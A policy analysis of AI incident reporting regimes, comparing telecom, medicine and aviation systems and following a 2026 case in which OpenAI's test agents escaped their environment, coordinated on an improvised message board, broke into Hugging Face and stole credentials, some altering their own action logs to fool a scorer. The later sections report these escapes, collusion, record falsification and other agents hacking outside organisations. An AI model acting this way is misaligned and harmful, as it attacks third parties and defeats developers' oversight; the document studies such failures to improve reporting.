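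The monitoring framework's researchers compared a language model with a panel of people on two questions about which incidents matched a description. The model differed from the people no more than they differed from each other, but the test was too small to prove that it was equally good. In an earlier comparison, *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024), three people's labels for five AI security incidents had an average overlap of 0.71, where 1 would mean identical labels. ChatGPT's overlap with them was only about 0.55. The best models of late 2026 are much stronger than those in these studies and would probably do better.

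A model can label each record plausibly and still produce a useless total. In the study of chatbots and self-harm, the model's count of harmful events in the AI Incident Database rose from 2 in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. The researchers read the records and found that almost all the increase came from two that described general patterns, including a statement by OpenAI about how many of its users showed signs of suicidal thinking.

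Language models are probably safest when used to code every report, flag possible duplicates and pass doubtful cases to a person. In work cited by Sidhu and colleagues, they also infer possible causes from incident reports for a fault tree, a diagram of how smaller failures combine into a larger one. But these causes remain guesses if the report leaves out the evidence. For example, a model can't work out which test the engineers skipped from an account that a bank's lawyers have reduced to "the agent accessed records outside its intended scope".

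Larger datasets have not settled which AI risks matter most either. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compared an expert ranking of 20 security risks with one based on a large collection of incidents. OWASP is a non-profit that publishes lists of common software weaknesses. The two rankings had a weighted kappa of 0.20, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57, so the agreement could be due to chance. Three of the risks could not be measured from incidents. The experts may be wrong, or public incidents may be unrepresentative.

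### Whether telecom reports led to fixes

Power cuts were the second most common cause of reported telecom incidents in 2011 and the fourth most common in 2012. ENISA therefore surveyed national regulators, 23 of which replied, and interviewed six operators. *Power Supply Dependencies in the Electronic Communications Sector* (Karsberg, Moulinos and Dekker, 2013) found that many power cuts had done more damage than they should have because existing protections had not worked as intended, a pattern that a single outage could not have shown. ENISA made eight recommendations, including regular checks of batteries and tests of generators at full load.

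It is much harder to tell whether operators followed this advice. In 2013, only 6 of the 23 regulators had policies specifically on power cuts. The *Report on the Current Cybersecurity Challenges and Dependencies in Electronic Communication Networks* from BEREC, the body of European telecom regulators, includes a 2023 survey that found national rules on emergency power for mobile networks still varied. In 2024, users lost 160 million hours to system failures involving power cuts. The losses might have been worse without ENISA's recommendations, but the yearly totals cannot show that. ENISA has continued to study recurring problems in depth. At a workshop on network resilience, it listed underground cables and national roaming among its subjects (ENISA, 2024).

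Faulty software updates have also remained among the leading causes. ENISA's *Telecom & Trust Services Incidents in 2020* attributes 40% of that year's lost hours to them. The figure was about 70% in 2023 and 30% in 2024. Their share of incidents fell from 24% to 15% over five years. Operators may have become better at testing updates, or the share may have fallen because cable cuts increased.

ENISA suggests that telecom networks may be becoming more resilient, since lost hours fell from 3,906 million in 2023 to 1,743 million in 2024 while reports increased. That is possible, but the 2020 total was only half the 2024 total, and one very large outage can greatly change a year's figure. Most countries have also lowered their reporting thresholds. NIS2 replaced the telecom reporting rules in October 2024, which may make later figures harder to compare with those from the first 13 years.

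The telecom record is therefore good evidence that pooled reports can reveal a recurring weakness, but much weaker evidence that a fix follows. ENISA could easily get better evidence on whether fixes follow by asking operators a year later whether they had tested their generators.

### A side effect found in medicine reports

Medicine has clearer examples of pooled reports leading to action. Drug companies and regulators exchange reports of suspected side effects in a format called E2B. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which brings together regulators and the drug industry, maintains the format. An E2B report has coded fields for the patient, the medicine and the reaction, and space for a written account of the case.

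In early 2021, doctors began to report unusual blood clots combined with low platelet counts in people who had received AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine. By 22 March, the EU's database of side effects, EudraVigilance, contained 86 cases of clots in veins of the brain or abdomen, and 18 of the patients had died. About 25 million people in the reporting countries had received the vaccine. That is roughly one reported case for every 290,000 people, so most hospitals would never have seen one. On 7 April, the European Medicines Agency concluded that the vaccine's product information should list the clots as a very rare side effect. Several countries restricted the vaccine to older people.

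The reports revealed the pattern but did not explain it. Doctors in Germany, Austria and Norway found the likely mechanism by testing patients' blood, which contained antibodies that activate platelets. Regulators knew from the pooled reports where to look, and could warn doctors and patients before anyone fully understood the cause.

The written accounts are the weak part of this system. Many leave out the patient's other medicines, test results or when symptoms began, so regulators have to go back to the doctor. Outside researchers often cannot read the accounts. The US Food and Drug Administration's public data files, for example, include the coded fields but not the written accounts. Leaving them out protects patients' privacy, but it also keeps researchers from judging whether a medicine caused the reactions they count.

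AI regulators would find it harder to copy this success. A vaccine has a fixed composition and a batch number, and health authorities know roughly how many people have received it. An AI agent can change with every update, prompt or new tool, and perhaps only its developer knows how widely people use it. Medicine regulators can also act on a pattern of reports by changing a product's approved uses or taking it off the market. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* argues that existing regulators could deal with some of the risks that AI incident reports reveal without new powers specific to AI.

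### Who reads the reports and what they must publish

Three ENISA employees wrote both of the reports on 2024, which together cover 232 incidents. National authorities had already selected and summarised the cases. Regulators with broader reporting duties will have much more to read. An AI authority would also need people who understand AI agents as well as NASA's analysts understand cockpits.

The authorities have very different duties to share what they learn.

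| Authority | What it must produce | When |
|---|---|---|
| CISA, under CIRCIA | Public findings and recommendations, without names | Every three months, once the final rule applies |
| ENISA, under NIS2 | Findings for national governments and CSIRTs | Every six months |
| ENISA, under the Cyber Resilience Act | A report on trends | First one due in September 2028 |
| AI Office, under the AI Act | No duty to publish the incident reports | No date |
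| California's Office of Emergency Services, under SB 53 | A summary of critical safety incidents, without names | Every year from 2027 |

The gap at the AI Office is the most serious for learning about AI. The monitoring framework paper points out that serious incident reports go to different parts of the EU system, and that nobody has a duty to combine or publish them. Unless the Commission chooses to do so, a hospital in Spain might never hear that a model it uses has failed in three other countries.

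California's summary may contain little detail because SB 53 covers so few developers and failures. If two companies report three incidents in a year, the state will struggle to describe them usefully without revealing who was involved.

CISA's publication duty is the most useful because it requires recommendations as well as statistics. But quarterly recommendations help only if analysts have had time to understand the incidents behind them. An understaffed agency could meet the deadline with general advice to install updates and use strong passwords.

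### What investigators find that forms miss

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents to find their causes, not to punish anyone. It can demand evidence, interview witnesses and examine the equipment. Lawyers cannot use its conclusions about probable cause in a lawsuit for damages, which makes it easier for the board to write frankly.

The US National Transportation Safety Board's inquiry into a fatal 2018 crash in Arizona shows how much an investigation can reveal about an AI failure. An Uber test car was driving itself at night when it hit a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and each time it changed the label it discarded her previous movements. It therefore failed to predict that she would cross the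 car's path. The designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a marked crossing.

The investigators also found that the safety driver had been watching her phone, that Uber had cut the crew from two people to one, and that the company had not properly assessed the risks of its tests. Someone filling in a form with one field for the root cause could truthfully write "human error" or "system failure", but another developer would not learn from either answer that the software should keep an object's past movements when its label changes.

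Cybersecurity briefly had a similar body in the US. The Department of Homeland Security set up the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2022, with members from government and industry. In 2024 the board reported on an intrusion in which attackers used a stolen Microsoft key to read senior US officials' email. It found that Microsoft should have retired the key two years before the intrusion. The company had stopped replacing such keys by hand after the process caused a major outage, and had not yet automated it. Few companies would volunteer that history on an incident form, and their own staff might not at first connect the outage with the theft.

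The board could not establish how the attackers had obtained the key, and it had no power to compel companies to provide evidence. But its review prompted Microsoft's president to tell Congress two months later that the company accepted responsibility for every problem the board had identified. In January 2025 the department dismissed the board's members while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into US telephone networks.

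Investigations take months or years, so no board could examine every misdirected letter from a bank's AI agent. Pooled reports can help investigators choose cases, for instance by showing that the same model has failed in several countries. Investigators can then obtain the logs, talk to the engineers and explain the failure in enough detail for others to prevent it. The NTSB also keeps a public record of whether companies and regulators have acted on its recommendations, which most incident databases do not do.

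## One incident followed through the regimes: the OpenAI and Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

In August 2026, outside investigators were able to read the logs of a serious AI failure, although they had none of the NTSB's powers. Over a weekend in July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI had given the agents hacking exercises in an environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet. It had also switched off some safeguards to measure their full abilities, but nobody had told them to attack another company. The agents got into Hugging Face's production servers, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

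### Who told whom

When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it knew that AI agents had broken in but not whose they were. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own. The main communications that have become public are listed below.

| Date (2026) | Who | Told whom | What |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 July | OpenAI | A software vendor | A vulnerability that its agents had exploited |
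| By 16 July | Hugging Face | Law enforcement and the public | An intrusion by AI agents of unknown origin |
| 20 July | OpenAI | Hugging Face | A probable link to OpenAI's own tests |
| 21 July | OpenAI | The public | Preliminary findings |
| 10 August | A state emergency-services official | California legislators | The intrusion did not meet the reporting threshold |
| 26 August | METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models | The public | Findings on what the agents did and why |
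| By 18 September | OpenAI | The EU's AI Office | The intrusion |
| By 14 October | The AI Office | OpenAI and Anthropic | Requests for more information |
| 16 November | California | A court | A lawsuit against OpenAI |
| By 24 November | The European Commission | OpenAI and Anthropic | Further questions |

OpenAI also describes earlier warnings in its technical report on the incident. On 26 May, an internal team saw an agent accessing the internet against the rules and using an improvised message board where agents left notes for one another. On 27 June, a monitoring alert led responders to a hacking test, and the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline, fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed the tests on 7 July, four days before the intrusion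 into Hugging Face began.

OpenAI does not appear to have told anyone outside the company about these warnings at the time, except for the vulnerability. The warnings were near misses or close to it, so reporting rules that depend on harm did not cover them.

### A disputed duty under the EU AI Act

OpenAI told the AI Office about the intrusion, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. Herbosch concludes that it did. In *AI Goes Off Script*, Fischer and Presta (2026) say the Act's definition of a serious incident arguably excludes the intrusion, because it led to none of the harms the Act lists. They note that the Commission's guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but the guidelines are not binding.

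The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. If that period began on 20 July, when OpenAI made the connection with Hugging Face, a report was due by about 25 July. OpenAI does not appear to have said publicly when it notified the AI Office or under which provision.

Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Andrš (2026) warns companies in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may still cover models they keep in-house. If it does not, OpenAI's duty might extend only to GPT-5.6 Sol, the public model that about one in twenty of the agents ran on.

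The AI Office judged the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered to be insufficient, according to a Euronews article summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Its information requests covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. Anthropic received one because one of its own models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Uuk notes that in November the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

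If OpenAI's documents were voluntary, the best-known AI incident notification in the EU may not have been a report under the Act. This affects what can be learned from the incident, because the Code requires a root-cause analysis after a serious incident report, while a developer that volunteers information can choose what to include until the AI Office asks for more.

The AI Office gained enforcement powers in August 2026, a few weeks after the intrusion. In September a Commission spokesman pointed out that it could restrict or even recall models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal cases could open in December or January. But lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers these incidents (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*), so a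 case may have to settle that question first.

### Why the event fell below California's threshold

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The San Francisco news site Mission Local also quotes Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, as saying it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law.

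Snow's conclusion is defensible but not legally certain. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, an analysis from the legal institute LawAI, Arnold and Llerena (2026) rule out three of the four kinds of critical safety incident because those require physical injury or very large damage. The remaining kind, deception, has three conditions.

The model must have used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena, writing in July, could not tell whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The deception must also have occurred outside a test designed to elicit it. This is arguably true, since OpenAI was testing hacking skills and not whether the agents would deceive it. Finally, the incident must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena find this the hardest condition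 to satisfy, because an intrusion with limited costs and no injuries falls far short of mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage.

METR's findings later strengthened the case that the first condition was met. Some agents had altered the records of their own actions, apparently to fool an automated scorer. Whether that counts as deceiving the developer is debatable, but it is much closer to the legal definition than anything public in July. METR published on 26 August, more than two weeks after Snow told legislators that the threshold was not met. SB 53 requires a company or an official to decide whether an incident is reportable before anyone has done the investigation that could settle it.

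The state might not have learned much from a mandatory report. OpenAI would have had until early August to file it, and its public announcement of 21 July already contained more than SB 53 requires in a report.

Fischer and Presta find that none of the known cases in which agents escaped their test environments clearly meets SB 53's definition, or the matching definitions in New York and Illinois. In August, OpenAI asked California to require monitoring for events such as break-ins while models are still in training or testing, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could burden OpenAI's smaller competitors but might still be necessary.

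No federal law clearly required a report. In September, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the White House's framework for frontier AI lacked a standard for public incident reporting. A month later, a White House task force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and it put a defence official in charge of designing the process (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The accompanying guidance from three agencies, including CISA, is voluntary.

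### What the victim may have had to report

Hugging Face may have had reporting duties under cybersecurity and data protection law, which apply to the organisation that suffers a breach. Its disclosure mentions law enforcement but no regulator. Authorities do not normally publish individual notifications, so the company may have filed several reports that are not public.

Hugging Face's duties under GDPR depend on whether the agents reached personal data. On 16 July, Hugging Face was still checking whether they had affected any customer or partner data. OpenAI's technical report mentions production credentials and "limited internal data", and METR found that agents had shared several private database records on their message board. None of this establishes a reportable breach, but it would have given Hugging Face reason to consider whether one had occurred. Once Hugging Face knew that personal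 data was involved, it would have had 72 hours to notify. NIS2 would have required an early warning within 24 hours if Hugging Face counts as a cloud service provider and the incident was significant.

If CISA's proposed CIRCIA rule had been in force, Hugging Face would probably have had to report under it as well, unless it counts as a small business. It is less clear whether OpenAI would have had to. Its agents had also compromised its own research systems, but the proposal leaves open whether a company's own agents can act "without lawful authority".

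Several other organisations each had a small part of the evidence. OpenAI found that, during the Hugging Face incident, agents had used exposed credentials to enter one account on each of four other services. An account's owner might see one odd login and have no reason to report it.

### Whether a portal would have joined the evidence

Hugging Face had a detailed record of the attack but no explanation for it. Its staff used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events and learned what the intruders had done and which credentials they had touched. The staff supposed that the attacker was using either a commercial model with its safeguards defeated or an open model without safeguards. The attack actually came from AI agents in a developer's own safety test. An official who had read only Hugging Face's account would reasonably have looked for criminals.

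OpenAI had the agents' instructions, actions and written reasoning, but it did not suspect until 19 July that they had attacked anyone. Even afterwards, OpenAI and Hugging Face each needed the other's information. METR relied partly on timelines from both companies for technical details of the attack.

The two companies connected the evidence themselves, apparently without any regulator's involvement. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity, contacted Hugging Face about exposed credentials and realised within a day that the activity and Hugging Face's incident were probably the same event. Hugging Face's public disclosure four days earlier had made the link easier to spot.

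Suppose the EU's single-entry point had existed in July and covered the AI Act. Hugging Face might have filed a report around 14 July on an intrusion by unknown agents. OpenAI would have had no intrusion to report until 20 July, and by then it was already talking to Hugging Face. The portal would have sent Hugging Face's report to a CSIRT and perhaps a data protection authority, and OpenAI's to the AI Office. ENISA could not have opened OpenAI's report unless the AI Act allowed it. A common reference number would not have linked the reports either, because the two companies would have filed separately.

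The portal could still have saved the authorities some time. OpenAI's report would have named Hugging Face, so an official with access to both files could have matched them in minutes. The data protection authority might then have learned that the stolen data was held by a company that could secure it, which would matter a great deal to the people whose data was stolen.

An earlier match would have required a report on the events of 5 July. If OpenAI had told an authority then that its agents had taken over an internal service, an analyst reading Hugging Face's report nine days later would have had good reason to phone OpenAI. That might have revealed the source several days sooner, though not in time to prevent the attack. But OpenAI acknowledges that its incident response leaders did not yet understand the significance of the message board, so their report would probably have described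 compromised software and left out the agents' cooperation.

GovAI's September policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, recommends requiring reports on near misses and on incidents during training, testing and internal use. This case supports the recommendation, as long as someone can compare those reports with the victims' reports.

### What a template would have recorded

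OpenAI's announcement of 21 July gives a fair idea of what the company could have written on a form due within days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted with the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes the same event very differently.

| Question | OpenAI's announcement, 21 July | METR's findings, 26 August |
|---|---|---|
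| How many agents took part? | No number | About 1,200 used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack |
| Which models? | GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model | The unreleased model powered about 95% of the agents |
| Why did they attack? | To obtain solutions to the test | Apparently more to learn how the test was scored |
| Did they hide anything? | Not mentioned | At least 20% showed interest in altering their records, and about 7% did so in small trials |
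| What contributed? | An extreme focus on solving the test | Many agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed |

The difference in motive is the most instructive. The agents had already found a way to work out the answers to their tasks. But many of them had read the research paper describing the test, and reasoned that a scorer would examine their records and disqualify answers obtained in the wrong way. Hundreds of agents broke into Hugging Face, mainly to look for clues about how to get past this check, which OpenAI had never implemented.

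Whoever filled in the cause on an incident form would probably have written "the models tried to steal the answers". That is close enough to satisfy most officials, and Mission Local still described the attack in much the same way in September. But a developer that read it would guard its answer keys, while METR's account suggests removing impossible tasks and keeping agents from contacting each other.

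METR also found that agents took risks for the group. Some agreed to experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results could help others cheat. More than 90% of the agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours joined the attack, even though they often recognised in their written reasoning that it was outside their assignment. None of the five reporting forms compared earlier has a question that would reveal this behaviour. The OECD's criteria come closest, with a question about whether several AI systems interacted.

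The altered records matter for every regime that relies on logs. Even a digital fingerprint filed with the first report would not reveal that an agent had falsified the logs beforehand. Developers therefore need to store records of agents' actions somewhere the agents cannot reach.

A final report on the Commission's form for general-purpose models could have included some of these findings, but someone would still have had to investigate the incident, which took far more work than filling in a form.

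### What the investigators needed and could not examine

Three researchers worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits. They started with about 285 agent transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI gave them a much broader one, bringing the total to about 1,300. The extra transcripts led them to revise and expand their report considerably. They also had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. To check for gaps, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript in which each was written. They concluded that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

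Most transcripts were far too long for a person to read, so the researchers had AI agents analyse them, using about $400,000 worth of computing that OpenAI provided free. One agent missed a large amount of data, and others described malicious behaviour too charitably. The agents also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR found no specific case of the agents misleading it, but could not rule this out. METR's figures are therefore good estimates rather than exact counts.

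Much of the incident was outside METR's agreed scope. METR did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its handling of the warnings in May, the later compromise of its own systems or its plans to prevent a repeat. It also did not investigate how the behaviour had arisen in training. The only public source for the on-call staff's advice on 27 June is OpenAI's own technical report, which no outsider has checked on that point. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that the investigators' report was good but barely covered OpenAI's organisational failures. The NTSB's inquiry into the Uber crash, by contrast, covered both the software and the company's decisions about staffing and risk.

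OpenAI could also remove non-public information before publication. METR states that, except where noted, nothing important to its conclusions was missing as a result. But it acknowledges that worry about discouraging other developers from inviting investigators influenced its judgement calls during drafting and redaction. An investigator with legal powers would not have this worry, because it would not depend on invitations.

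Some evidence may also have been unavailable. When OpenAI restarted the internal service on 6 July, the switch to a fresh installation erased the earlier message board, according to METR. OpenAI says it had preserved the old system's storage, but METR saw only one transcript from before the change. GovAI recommends that regulators specify what data developers must keep and require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. With both rules in place, investigators could have examined how the agents began cooperating.

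All the public lessons from the intrusion come from documents that no reporting regime required anyone to publish. The confidential notification to the AI Office may contain more lessons, but the office has no duty to share them.

### What the lawsuit may do to the next disclosure

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, the Los Angeles Times reported, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The state's attorney general had announced an investigation by September.

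People who worry about candour can point to OpenAI's published documents. In its technical report, OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response" and describes the advice not to stop the test. Engineers at other companies can learn from those passages, but a plaintiff's lawyer would quote them too. A cautious lawyer at another developer might now advise against writing such a report, as many lawyers did after courts ordered companies to hand over their investigators' reports on cyberattacks. Arnold and Llerena warned in July that while reporting stays voluntary, companies that offer information will face more scrutiny than those that cooperate less.

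The opposing view is that the state is suing over the safeguards, not the disclosure. If describing a failure protected a company from being sued for it, developers could publish a thorough report instead of taking precautions. The victim and the public would then have less chance of redress. A lawsuit can also compel the disclosure of evidence about management decisions that METR had agreed not to examine. OpenAI also had limited room to stay silent, because Hugging Face had already announced the attack and was looking for its source.

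There is little evidence yet on which effect is stronger. Anthropic and Meta disclosed their own incidents in the months after the intrusion, and in October Anthropic revealed that a model had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a real government website during testing. The prospect of legal trouble had evidently not stopped companies from disclosing. But these disclosures came before California went to court, and a few weeks is too short to see a change in what lawyers allow companies to disclose.

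The lawsuit will probably discourage reporting most for failures that stay inside a company, and least for attacks that a victim can discover. A developer that finds another improvised message board that has done no harm now has a stronger reason to fix it quietly. GovAI's proposal to pilot safe harbours for early, candid reports would help most here. Lawmakers could follow aviation, where the protection for pilots excludes accidents. A developer that promptly reported a warning like the one on 27 June would get some protection, but would remain liable if it carried on and its agents then attacked someone.

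### An unusually public case

Few AI failures will produce this much evidence. The victim, Hugging Face, was an AI company that could analyse the attack itself and chose to publish what it found. It released a further 23-page report in late July (Fortune, 2026). The developer was famous, under pressure to explain itself and willing to let outsiders read its agents' reasoning. A hospital or a small retailer would probably have noticed less and published nothing, and the developer might then have had no reason to give outsiders access.

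Disclosure went less well in other cases that year. Fischer and Presta report that Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when a newspaper asked for comment. When an OpenAI agent breached the statistics portal of Australia's Medicare system, OpenAI waited a month before telling the government, and later apologised for not sharing its preliminary findings sooner. A shared intake with staged reports could have helped in Australia, since OpenAI could have filed a few facts immediately and added the rest later. It would also have given the company a better place to report than the general public inbox it used.
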